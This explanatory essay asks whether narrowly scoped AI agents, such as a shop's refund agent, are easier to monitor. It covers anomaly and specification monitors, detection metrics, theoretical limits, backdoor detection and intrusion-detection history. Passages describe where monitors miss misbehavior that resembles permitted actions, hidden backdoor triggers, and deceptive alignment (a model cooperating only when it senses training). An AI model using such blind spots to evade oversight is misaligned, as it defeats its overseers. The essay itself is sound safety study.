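# Narrow Deployment Scope and the Monitoring of AI Behavior

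## What does it mean to give an AI system a narrow scope, and what does a monitor do?

A company that deploys an AI system can give it one job or let it handle almost any request. Both kinds of system now run on large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. Developers can connect these models to other software so that they can also take actions, such as sending a message or changing a database record. A common argument in AI safety holds that a system with one job is easier to supervise, because people know what it ought to be doing and anything else should stand out. The question is whether that is true and, if so, how much easier it is.

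The *intended scope* of a system is the set of requests, actions and conditions that its operator means it to handle. A *scoped agent* acts in one stated role or task, while a *general assistant* accepts almost any request from its users. A *monitor* is a program, model or person that watches a system in use and raises an alarm or stops the system.

### The refund agent

The running example is an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. When a customer opens a chat, the agent verifies their identity, looks up the order, and applies the shop's rules. It then starts the refund, refuses it, or hands the case to a person. The shop also has a general assistant that runs on the same model. Staff use it to draft emails, write code, and summarize contracts, and because it can access the order database, they sometimes ask it to issue refunds too.

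Such agents are commercially available. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services announced new customer-service agents on November 30, 2026. Other retailers give their agents a wider scope. *Crocs Puts One AI Agent in Charge of Sales and Service* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the shoe company's agent, Rivet, which recommends shoes, answers sizing questions, tracks orders and processes returns in a single conversation.

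*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders to test whether agents follow rules. The agent has 15 *tools*, which are functions it can call. Seven change the database, and the other eight look things up, calculate, or transfer the customer to a human. The shop's published policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, serve one customer per conversation, and get an explicit yes before it changes anything. The agent may accept a return only if the order's status is "delivered", and the refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has.

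### Four things that can be narrow

An AI system's scope can be narrow in the requests it receives, the actions and data available to it, the capabilities of its underlying model, or the tasks it is instructed to do. Operators can narrow any one of these without narrowing the others.

Instructions are the easiest part of a system to change. A developer writes a *system prompt*, a standing text that the model receives before every conversation, telling it, for example, to handle only refunds. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) turned general models into 21 role agents this way, then sent them factual exam questions from unrelated subjects. Across 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the agents failed to refuse 12% of the plain questions on average. When another model rewrote the questions to look relevant to the agent's role, the agents failed to refuse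 71%. Newer models may well do better, but a system prompt still doesn't limit what customers can type or remove the underlying model's ability to answer.

Instructions may also affect an AI's behavior inside the scope less than the people who write them expect. When Yao and colleagues deleted the shop's policy from the prompt, the share of retail tasks that GPT-4o completed fell only from 61% to 57%. They suggest that the agent had mostly been using its tools in a common-sense way and relying little on the policy. In a simulated airline, where the rules are more arbitrary, GPT-4o's score fell from 33% to 11% when they deleted the policy.

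To narrow the requests, the shop could replace the chat box with a form that has fields for the order number and item and a menu of reasons. Hardly any strange requests would then arrive. But the agent behind the form might still have all 15 tools, and if it misread an order, it could cancel the wrong purchase or overwrite an address. If the agent reads product descriptions or notes on an order, it also receives input from whoever wrote them, and that input doesn't pass through the form.

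Cutting an agent's actions and data means taking tools away. An agent that only returns delivered goods could manage with about six of the 15 tools: two that find the customer, two that show the customer's profile and orders, one that starts a return and one that calls a human. It then cannot change an address, whatever a customer writes to it. It can still give medical advice in the chat, because talking needs no tool. It can also make mistakes with the return tool, whose inputs are an order number, a list of items and a payment method, with nothing to identify the person in the conversation. The database software rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but only the written policy stops the agent from returning a stranger's order.

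Finally, an operator can narrow what the model is able to do. A small model trained only on refund conversations might be unable to write malicious code or explain chemistry. The refund agent in the example has no such limit, since it shares its model with the general assistant. Even a model trained only on refunds could issue wrong ones, and it might issue more of them if that training also made it weaker at reasoning. In the simulated shop, GPT-3.5 called tools with nonexistent customer, product or order numbers about twice per task, compared with roughly once every two tasks for GPT-4o. This is only a hint that a narrow model would make more mistakes, because GPT-3.5 was weaker in general, not narrower.

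For a monitor, fewer kinds of request mean more uniform incoming text, and fewer tools mean a shorter, more regular log of actions. A narrow system prompt guarantees neither, but it gives the monitor a written standard to compare the agent's actions against, even when the agent ignores the prompt.

### Three styles of monitoring

The oldest approach is to match known bad patterns. Someone compiles a list of attacks or failures, such as a phrase that customers have used to trick agents or a card number with a history of fraud, and the monitor searches for them. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, a project page from the University of California, Davis, says that the weaknesses of programs that run with an administrator's powers are often subtle and very hard to find. A monitor that relies on a list of these weaknesses will miss any that nobody has found yet.

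In *anomaly detection*, the monitor learns from a record of normal activity and flags departures from it, so it needs no list of attacks. Given a few months of refund logs, it might learn that the agent nearly always reads an order before returning anything from it, and that few refunds exceed $200. The monitor does need a good sample of normal behavior in advance. Any fraud in the sample teaches it to accept fraud, and a sample that leaves out the January rush of gift returns leads it to flag honest customers.

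With *specification-based monitoring*, people write down what the system may do, and the monitor flags everything else. The Davis project proposed this for its privileged programs. For the refund agent, the shop's policy already contains much of what the specification needs. A short program can check that the order's status was "delivered" and that the money went to a permitted account. The policy's ban on "subjective recommendations or comments" is harder to check because it requires a judgment about language. Since this kind of monitoring does not depend on past attacks or past traffic, it can pass a legitimate refund of a kind that has never occurred before. However, it works only if someone can say what is allowed and gets it right.

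The case for narrow scope relies on anomaly detection and specification-based monitoring, because both start from a description of proper behavior, and that description should be shorter for a small job. Nobody could write the equivalent of the shop's policy for an assistant that both drafts contracts and debugs code. Narrow scope helps less with searching for known attacks, because a phrase that tricks language models is worth searching for in narrow and broad systems alike.

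### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Monitors of the last two styles flag what is unfamiliar or unlisted, but their operators want to catch harm. An unusual input, an unusual action and a harmful action can each happen without the others.

Suppose a customer asks in rhyming couplets to return a kettle, and the agent processes the return correctly. Only the input is unusual. If a customer makes an ordinary request and the agent reads the same order forty times before issuing the right refund, the agent's action is unusual but harmless. Now suppose a customer who bought two similar lamps asks to return one, and the agent returns the other. The customer gets the wrong refund, even though the request and the tool call both look ordinary.

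Mistakes like the lamp are common in tests. Yao and colleagues examined 36 retail tasks that GPT-4o had failed and found that 55% of the failures came from a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer. The faulty tool calls were usually the right kind of call with a wrong value. Another 25% of the failures were wrong decisions, such as exchanging one item before dealing with the second when the customer wanted to exchange two and the rules allowed only one exchange per order. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists similar failures as typical of customer service, including wrong information, broken policies, unfinished transactions and misread intentions, and most of these failures could look normal in a log.

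Research on image recognition draws this distinction more sharply. Many monitors for neural networks try to detect *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, which are unlike those the system was built or tested for. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should instead reject the network's wrong answers, whether or not the input is unusual. In one of their examples, a network that classifies small photographs was right on 94% of the originals and 80% of the same pictures after a moderate increase in brightness. A monitor that rejected every brightened picture would reject four correct answers for each error it stopped, and it would miss the network's errors on 6% of the originals. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard.

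Unfamiliarity can still be a warning sign, since networks tend to get worse as inputs move away from what they learned. But the edge of the intended scope and the edge of what the model handles well are separate boundaries, and both need to be tracked. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the system may have seen too few pictures of that sign to recognize it. Similarly, the refund agent may mishandle a return on an order paid for by a now uncommon method, even though the request is within its job.

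### How to score a monitor

If 10 of 1,000 conversations with the refund agent contain misbehavior, the *base rate*, the share of all conversations that are bad, is 1%. If a monitor flags 8 of those 10, its *detection rate* is 80%. If it also flags 99 of the 990 normal conversations, its *false-positive rate* is 10%. The base rate affects the number of false alarms per correct alarm, but not the detection rate or the false-positive rate.

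Most monitors give each case a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more normal ones, so one pair of detection and false alarm rates describes only one threshold. The *AUROC* summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three normal conversations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two bad ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the bad conversation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

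*FPR95* fixes the threshold instead. It is the false-positive rate at the setting where the monitor correctly recognizes 95% of the target class, which researchers call the positive class. Here papers part ways, because some treat the unfamiliar inputs as positive and others the normal ones. The same monitor then gets two different scores. Imagine one that sees 100 normal requests and 20 unfamiliar ones:

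| Positive class | Threshold | What FPR95 counts | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar requests | Monitor flags 19 of the 20 unfamiliar requests | Normal requests it also flags: 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Normal requests | Monitor passes 95 of the 100 normal requests | Unfamiliar requests it also passes: 4 of 20 | 20% |

The upper row is a rate of false alarms, and the lower row is a rate of misses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, uses the lower one, defining FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar samples that the detector takes for normal. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without explanation. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, note that some papers don't specify which class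 they treat as positive. Readers can therefore compare FPR95 values from two papers only after checking the definition in each.

A detector with a good AUROC can also perform badly at a particular threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a detector on a network trained to recognize ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They fixed one threshold, at which the detector flagged 5% of normal pictures, and showed it unfamiliar pictures from several collections. It missed 4% of the pictures in a collection of everyday objects, where its AUROC was 0.99, and 51% of the photographs of house numbers, where its AUROC was 0.90. An operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which kind of unfamiliar input the detector will receive.

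### What would count as evidence

Evidence that narrow scope helps monitoring has to compare narrower systems with broader ones, and the best test would run the same monitor on systems that differ only in scope. For the shop, experimenters would plant the same wrongful refunds in the logs of the refund agent and the general assistant, set the monitor to the same false-positive rate on both, and count how many it catches in each. An anomaly detector has to learn what is normal for each system separately, so it should get the same amount of normal activity from both. Ideally, the experimenters would also narrow one thing at a time, for instance by cutting the agent's tools from 15 to six while keeping its prompt and customers the same.

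The choice of misbehavior can determine the result of the test in advance. If the planted cases are chemistry lessons, the refund agent's monitor can catch them easily, but the assistant's monitor has nothing to catch, because teaching chemistry is part of the assistant's job. Wrongful refunds are a fairer test because they are wrong in both systems.

Much of the available research doesn't measure whether narrow scope makes an agent easier to monitor. Lei and colleagues recorded whether agents themselves refused off-topic questions, and Yao and colleagues checked whether the shop's database ended up in the right state, but neither used a monitor to watch the agent. A study that runs a monitor only on narrow agents gives a detection rate but no rate for broader agents to compare it with. If a monitor caught 80% of the wrongful refunds in both the refund agent's log and the assistant's, at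 the same false-positive rate, then narrow scope would not have improved detection of that kind of misbehavior.

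## Why would a narrower range of normal behavior make misbehavior easier to spot?

Intuitively, a strange event is easier to notice when normal behavior varies less. A database script would be alarming in the log of an agent that only handles refunds, but not in the log of an assistant that writes code all day. We can use some probability theory to turn this intuition into an argument and check each step, though some steps are weaker than others.

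### A ceiling on every monitor

Let *P* be the distribution of normal behavior, meaning how often each possible event occurs when the system works properly, and let *Q* be the distribution of misbehavior. A monitor's detection rate is its chance of raising an alarm under *Q*, and its false-positive rate is its chance of raising one under *P*.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions, TV for short, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same outcome. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same event. Since "the monitor raises an alarm" is one such outcome, it follows at once that

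detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022), a paper on data leaks from generative models, takes this bound from the literature on hypothesis testing. The bound holds whether the monitor is a list of rules, a neural network or a person reading logs. The best monitor reaches the bound by flagging exactly those events that are more likely under *Q* than under *P*.

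TV also limits accuracy and AUROC. If half of all events are bad, the best detector is right with probability ½(1 + TV), according to *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), so a TV of 0.2 allows 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The AUROC can be at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.68 for the same TV. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) constructs a case in which a detector reaches that limit, so no lower limit holds in general.

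To see what narrowing does, suppose a monitor records only the main action in each session. In normal use, the shop's general assistant runs code in 30% of sessions and issues a refund in 5%. The refund agent issues a refund in 80% and never runs code. Now consider two kinds of misbehavior, one that always involves running code to copy the customer database and one that always involves a wrongful refund. With these invented figures, the distances are:

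| Misbehavior | TV for the general assistant | TV for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code that copies the customer database | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Wrongful refund | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The best monitor for database theft flags every session that runs code. It catches all the thefts in both systems, with false alarms in 30% of the assistant's normal sessions and none of the refund agent's. The best monitor for wrongful refunds flags every refund, which causes false alarms in 5% of the assistant's normal sessions and 80% of the narrower refund agent's. Narrowing *P* helps only if it moves *P* away from *Q*, and for wrongful refunds it moved *P* closer.

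A sensible monitor would compare each refund with the order behind it rather than flag every refund. That comparison uses the same evidence whichever system issued the refund, so there is no obvious reason for it to work better on the refund agent than on any other system.

The ceiling applies to a single event, but evidence can accumulate across events. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that if single events have a distance of TV, then batches of *n* independent events have a distance of at least 1 − 2e^(−*n*·TV²/2). With a TV of 0.2, a batch of 200 sessions has a distance of at least 0.96. A monitor that is nearly useless on one refund could therefore catch a fault that affects every refund. It gains much less from the batch if only one session is bad.

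### Learning what is normal

The best possible monitor requires exact knowledge of *P* and *Q*. An anomaly detector has only a log of past events, and some normal events will be missing from it. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate how many, as part of their work on German ciphers during the Second World War:

chance that the next normal event is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ events logged

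Removing one event from the log leaves another of the same type unless that type occurred only once. The share of logged events whose type occurs only once is therefore the share that would have been new if each had arrived last.

Suppose that each of the shop's systems has logged 10,000 normal sessions, sorted into types by which tools the system used and in what order. Suppose also that 3 types occur exactly once in the refund agent's log, compared with 4,000 in the general assistant's. These figures, which are invented too, give the next normal session a 0.03% chance of being a new type for the refund agent and a 40% chance for the assistant. If the monitor flags every new type, these are also its false-positive rates. At 10,000 sessions a day per system, it would raise about 3 false alarms a day for the refund agent and 4,000 for the assistant.

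*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates proofs that, on average, the estimate is very close in absolute terms to the true share of unseen events, whatever the distribution. Its proportional error can still be large, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can guarantee a small one without assumptions about the distribution. The refund agent's 3 could easily have been a 1 or a 6 by chance. The formula also assumes that tomorrow's sessions come from the same source as the log, and this assumption fails during a January rush of gift returns.

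A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a type. Nearly every session is new for both systems if two sessions match only when every word of the chat is the same, while hardly any session is new for either if they match whenever the last tool call is the same. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) avoids types by counting the logged events that lie farther than some distance *r* from all the others, but someone still has to choose *r*. A small *r* produces more false alarms, and a large one lets more misbehavior pass as familiar.

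The calculation also leaves out *Q*. It predicts how often a monitor will flag honest sessions, which may be rare for a narrow system. But the monitor would still miss a wrongful refund that follows the usual sequence of tool calls.

### When misbehavior is rare

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained why it can still make a monitor useless. The example is a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

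share of real alarms = *b·d* ÷ (*b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Even if the monitor detects every intrusion, *f* must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Lowering detection to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, while raising *f* to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%. False alarms outnumber real ones unless *f* is very low, because *f* applies to almost all of the traffic and *d* to a tiny part of it.

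Now suppose that one of the shop's 10,000 daily sessions is bad and that the monitor has a 90% chance of catching it:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.03% | 3 | 23% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |

The rates of 40% and 0.03% are the estimates above for the assistant and the refund agent. If the detection rate really were 90% for both, narrow scope would turn an unworkable monitor into one whose alerts a single employee could follow up on every day.

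That employee's tolerance for false alarms also matters. Axelsson knew of no experiments measuring this in security staff, but studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half of its alarms were false.

Rare misbehavior also makes a large total variation (TV) distance less reassuring. In the earlier example, wrongful-refund sessions had a TV of 0.95 from normal ones, but the monitor that achieved this separation flagged 5% of normal sessions, or 500 a day. An operator needs a monitor that detects misbehavior well while flagging very few normal sessions. Catching 90% of bad sessions while flagging only 0.01% of normal ones requires a TV of at least 0.8999, but a TV that high doesn't guarantee that such a monitor exists.

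Axelsson's figures assume that each intrusion shows up as one event. Axelsson acknowledged that this may be unfair to anomaly detection, which often looks for a change of user, such as an intruder logged in under someone else's name. If the intruder stays for a week, the detector can combine evidence from many events.

### What normal examples can teach

A monitor that flags everything new is crude. A better one would accept new events that resemble normal work and flag the rest, without any examples of misbehavior to learn from. Learning theorists have asked when any algorithm can do this reliably.

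Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, start with a fixed set of possible detection rules, such as all those a certain neural network could compute. They call OOD detection *learnable* if some algorithm, given more and more normal examples, gets as close as desired to the best rule in the set. The rate at which it does so must hold for every pair of normal and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

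If every pair is possible, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where the menu contains only one way to divide events. This is because the same event can be normal or OOD, and the best decision about it then depends on how common OOD events are, which normal examples can't reveal.

Ruling out overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem that involves the menu's *VC dimension*, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of events that the rules can divide into normal and unfamiliar in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for a learner to succeed when it has examples of both classes. Here it is not enough if the menu has a rule to flag any given event and there is no limit to how many different events a rule can accept.

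They also find cases where detection is learnable. For standard fully connected networks with no overlap, this is true exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. In the simplest version of this case, the menu also has to contain nearly every conceivable rule, so the monitor in effect memorizes which events are normal. That is practical for a form with a few drop-down lists. Chat messages of limited length are technically finite too, but there are far too many of them for the theorem to help much.

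Detection can also be learnable if only a limited number of normal distributions are possible. For each distribution, the set of available rules must then include one rule that is close to the best both at accepting normal events and at rejecting every kind of out-of-distribution event that might occur alongside them. Fang and colleagues conclude that one detector should not be expected to work everywhere.

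In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) tried an easier standard, which lets the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. Even then, a lack of overlap between normal and bad events was not enough to make detection learnable, because any finite log fits infinitely many definitions of normal. They show that if a share *b* of events is bad, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below *b*(1 − *b*) in every case. If 1% of events are bad, that limit is 0.99%, barely better than the 1% error rate of a monitor that accepts everything. The proof also refuted a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

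Monitoring becomes easier if the designer knows that bad events are always at least a certain distance from normal ones. The monitor can then accept everything within that distance of a logged normal event and flag the rest. It never accepts a bad event, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as the log grows. However, nobody can say in advance how long the log must be unless there is also a known limit on the size of the region that normal events occupy. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, for any chosen accuracy, a fixed number of examples is enough when both the minimum distance and the size limit are known.

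The need for coverage is probably the closest thing to a proof that narrow scope helps. The log has to contain an event near almost every place where normal behavior occurs, and a larger region has more places to cover. If each event has two numerical features, a region twice as wide in each needs about four times as many neighborhoods to cover it. With ten features, it needs about a thousand times as many. Experiments that vary the number of classes in an image recognizer test a related prediction.

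But the gap and the size of the region are separate assumptions, and narrowing a system's scope affects only the size. A wrongful refund can be nearly identical to a legitimate one, with the same amount, date and product but the wrong customer. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results without a fixed gap, provided that normal and bad events never overlap and that the probability density of each kind changes no faster than a known limit. For refunds, even assuming no overlap is a lot to assume.

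### Rarity depends on the description

Many anomaly detectors estimate a *probability density*, which measures how tightly normal examples cluster around each point, and flag the points where it is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that this could fail for image models, which sometimes assigned higher density to unfamiliar pictures than to the kind they were trained on. A natural explanation was that the models had estimated the density badly.

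Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density estimate would not fix this, because density depends on how people choose to describe the data. Suppose that 10% of normal refunds fall between $1 and $10 and the other 90% between $10 and $100, spread evenly within each range. The small refunds are slightly denser per dollar, at 1.1% against 1.0%. On a logarithmic scale, where both ranges have the same width, the large refunds are on average nine times as dense. A monitor that flags the less dense range would therefore flag the large refunds on the dollar scale and the small ones on the logarithmic scale.

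More generally, any continuous data with nonzero density everywhere can be re-described, without losing information, so that its points have almost any densities one likes. With two or more features, the re-description can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the problem with an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and the rest are nearly black. People would find the white pixels odd, but white has the same density as black because the black pixels are spread over a range of shades a thousand times wider. A density-based detector would flag only a rare dark gray.

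The proofs do not apply directly to discrete events, such as sequences of tool calls, but choosing how to categorize those events raises the same difficulty. Le Lan and Dinh recommend making prior knowledge explicit, for instance by comparing the density of normal data with the designer's stated guess about *Q*, the distribution of anomalies. Narrow scope may help most with this guess, since a shop has some idea of what refund fraud looks like, while a guess about everything that could go wrong in the general assistant would be much vaguer.

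### Hidden triggers in simple and complex models

An operator can also narrow the model itself, so that it computes simpler functions. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether this makes backdoors easier to detect. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger.

They set up a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function that answers yes or no. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker writes an altered function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

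With the best strategy, the defender's chance of losing is proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class of functions, up to a maximum of one half, since guessing wins half the time. Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000. If the VC dimension is 100, the product is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If the VC dimension is 100,000, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

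To win, the defender records the function's answers on a sample of inputs small enough that it will probably miss the altered ones. The defender then learns a function of the same class from these answers and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the actual answer differs from the majority prediction. In a simple class, a modest sample determines the rest of the function, so a hidden exception conflicts with the prediction, whereas in a complex class the exception could just as well be part of the original function.

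The theorem depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original function, the defender could do no better than guess, even in a class with a VC dimension of 1. The theorem also assumes that the defender has unlimited computing time. With realistic limits, defense still works for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently, but it fails for the broad class of circuits of moderate size if certain cryptographic tools exist, including one that can scramble a program so thoroughly that its inner workings reveal nothing useful.

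Some simple models are much easier to defend against backdoors. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs must come after an unusually long series. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how many questions led to the answer.

The refund agent would get this benefit only from replacing the model, not from a narrower system prompt. Christiano and colleagues are also cautious about applying their theorem to misbehavior that nobody planted. They are interested in backdoors because of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when they are absent. They point out that the trigger would not be chosen at random in that case. A defense that relies on learning is also less convincing when learning produced the problem.

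### Misbehavior has to look different

The case for narrow scope depends on misbehavior looking different from permitted work. This is plausible when an agent does something outside its job, such as a refund agent trying to copy the customer database, but much less plausible when it causes harm through actions it is permitted to take.

Suppose the refund agent returns a stranger's order. It uses the usual tool, the amount is ordinary, and the money goes to a payment method on the order owner's profile. If the monitor sees only the tool call, honest and wrongful returns may have the same distribution. If they do, the total variation distance between them is zero, and no monitor can do better than guessing, however few things the agent normally does. If the shop also logs which customer passed the identity check, a mismatch with the order's owner reveals the wrongful return, and the same log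 entry would reveal it in the general assistant.

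## What did computer security learn from monitoring single-purpose programs and devices?

Security researchers have long relied on the idea that misbehavior looks different from permitted work. Dorothy Denning based her 1987 paper, *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, on the premise that people who exploit a computer's weaknesses will use it abnormally. An intruder with a stolen password might log in at an odd hour and browse through directories, while the account's owner normally edits and compiles programs. Denning proposed keeping a statistical profile of each user's habits and flagging departures from it.

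People change their habits, though, and researchers later turned to things that behave more consistently, such as single programs, household devices and factory controllers. Their results are probably the longest record on whether narrow behavior is easy to monitor. The record is messy because few of the experiments directly compared a narrow system with a broad one.

### From users to programs

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues profiled programs instead of users. They picked programs that run with an administrator's powers. Such programs can do more damage than an ordinary user, but their range of behavior is limited and fairly stable over time. Some also accept network connections, through which outside attacks arrive. To do any damage, a program has to make *system calls*, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, reserve memory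 and so on. The monitor therefore records only the order of these calls.

Suppose a normal run produces these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The monitor slides a window along the run and records which calls follow which at a distance of one, two or three places. It records, for instance, that "read" or "getrlimit" can come directly after "open", and that "mmap" comes two places after it. If a new run has "open" as its fourth call instead of "mmap", four of its pairs are missing from the record, such as "open" directly followed by "open". A run of eight calls contains 18 pairs at these distances, so the mismatch rate is 4 in 18, or 22%.

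Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages designed to cover as many normal variations as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs. New pairs almost stopped appearing after the first 3,000 calls. Turing and Good's reasoning implies that little normal behavior is missing from such a log, at least of the kind the test messages exercised.

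They then ran three successful attacks on sendmail. With a window of six calls, one attack had a mismatch rate of 4.1%, and another had between 1.5% and 4.2% depending on the run. The third, which lets an outsider modify certain files by email, had a rate of only 0.3%. Normal mail had a rate of zero only because the researchers had added every normal mismatch to the notes, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998), a follow-up, covered several more programs and also recorded normal behavior in live use.

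The scores did not rank events by harm. Two accounts endlessly forwarding the same message to each other, which was not an attack, scored 1.8%, six times as much as the third attack. Ordinary programs checked against sendmail's profile scored between 5% and 32%, more than any of the attacks. So the method was very good at detecting that a different program was running but only fairly good at detecting that sendmail was doing something harmful.

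The researchers also profiled lpr, a smaller program that handles printing, and needed only 534 patterns. It was easier to tell apart from other programs than sendmail was, presumably because its behavior is more limited. But the one attack they ran on lpr was no easier to spot than those on sendmail, scoring 1.4%, which was lower than most of the sendmail runs.

Forrest and colleagues expected their monitor to miss some attacks. An intruder who logs in with someone else's password might not change how any privileged program behaves. The monitor would also miss an attacker who takes a file just before a program restricts access to it, because the program still makes its usual calls. It also ignored the values passed with each call, such as which file a program opened. A monitor that ignored such values would not detect that the refund agent had returned the wrong lamp.

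### Why so few networks used anomaly detection

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson published *Outside the Closed World*, which examines why hardly anyone ran anomaly detection on working networks after two decades of research. Most of the tools in use matched activity against known attacks. An anomaly detector has to recognize activity unlike any of its examples. Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning was poorly suited to this because it is best at recognizing things similar to its examples.

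Even within one network, normal traffic can vary widely from one minute to the next in the amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications. Averaging over hours makes the traffic look steadier, but it can hide a short attack.

Errors also matter more in network monitoring than in product recommendation. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm on a network takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Axelsson's base-rate argument applies in full to network monitoring.

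Even a correct alarm may not be much use. An operator who learns that some traffic is unusual still has to find out whether it is an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. The answer often depends on local rules, which can't be learned from traffic data. File sharing, for example, may be acceptable at a university and forbidden at a company. The shop would likewise have to investigate an alert about an unusual sequence of tool calls, but it could act at once on an alert that the customer never passed the identity check, because a written rule requires that check.

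Sommer and Paxson's main advice was to keep the detector's task narrow. They said researchers should decide which attacks they want to catch, and why those attacks would look different, before choosing an algorithm. This advice applies to the detector rather than the system it monitors, so the shop could follow it without changing its general assistant, by building a monitor that looks only for wrongful refunds. Their observations about the diversity of traffic do support narrowing the system itself, but they did not measure how much that would help.

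More than a decade later, Hamza, Habibi Gharakheili and colleagues (2023) still wrote, in *Detecting Anomalous Microflows in IoT Volumetric Attacks*, that anomaly detection had had very limited success in operation. They were more hopeful about the "Internet of Things" (cameras, plugs, bulbs and other networked devices), because traffic from these devices is far more predictable than traffic from general-purpose computers.

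### Devices that publish their own limits

Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019) built on that predictability in an internet standard, *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (RFC 8520). They observe that the internet grew up around general-purpose computers, whose owners decide how to use them. A light bulb has a specific purpose, so any other use is by definition unintended. If its intended uses need only a few kinds of connection, the manufacturer can list them.

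A Manufacturer Usage Description, or MUD, is a file that describes the network access a device needs. When the device joins a network, it provides the file's web address. The network's management software fetches the file and turns it into rules for the router or switch. A bulb's file might permit connections only to the service that controls it. A printer's might let anyone send print jobs but limit access to the management page to the local network. The local administrator makes the final decision about what to enforce.

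Lear and colleagues exclude general-purpose computers from the standard because manufacturers cannot foresee a specific pattern of communication for them. They also warn that the standard alone does not suit single-use devices that communicate very broadly.

For *Verifying and Monitoring IoTs Network Behavior using MUD Profiles* (2019), Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues recorded 28 household devices for six months and generated a profile for each from its traffic. A limited set of fixed rules was enough for 22 of them. A blood pressure monitor needed four rules, two for looking up its server's address and two for exchanging data with that server. One security camera also had a single job, but to stream video to its owner's phone it contacted an arbitrary range of addresses and ports. The manufacturer could have avoided this by running its servers on fixed addresses and ports. The Amazon Echo,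 a voice-controlled speaker, was harder to profile because users can add new skills to it, so nobody can list its connections in advance.

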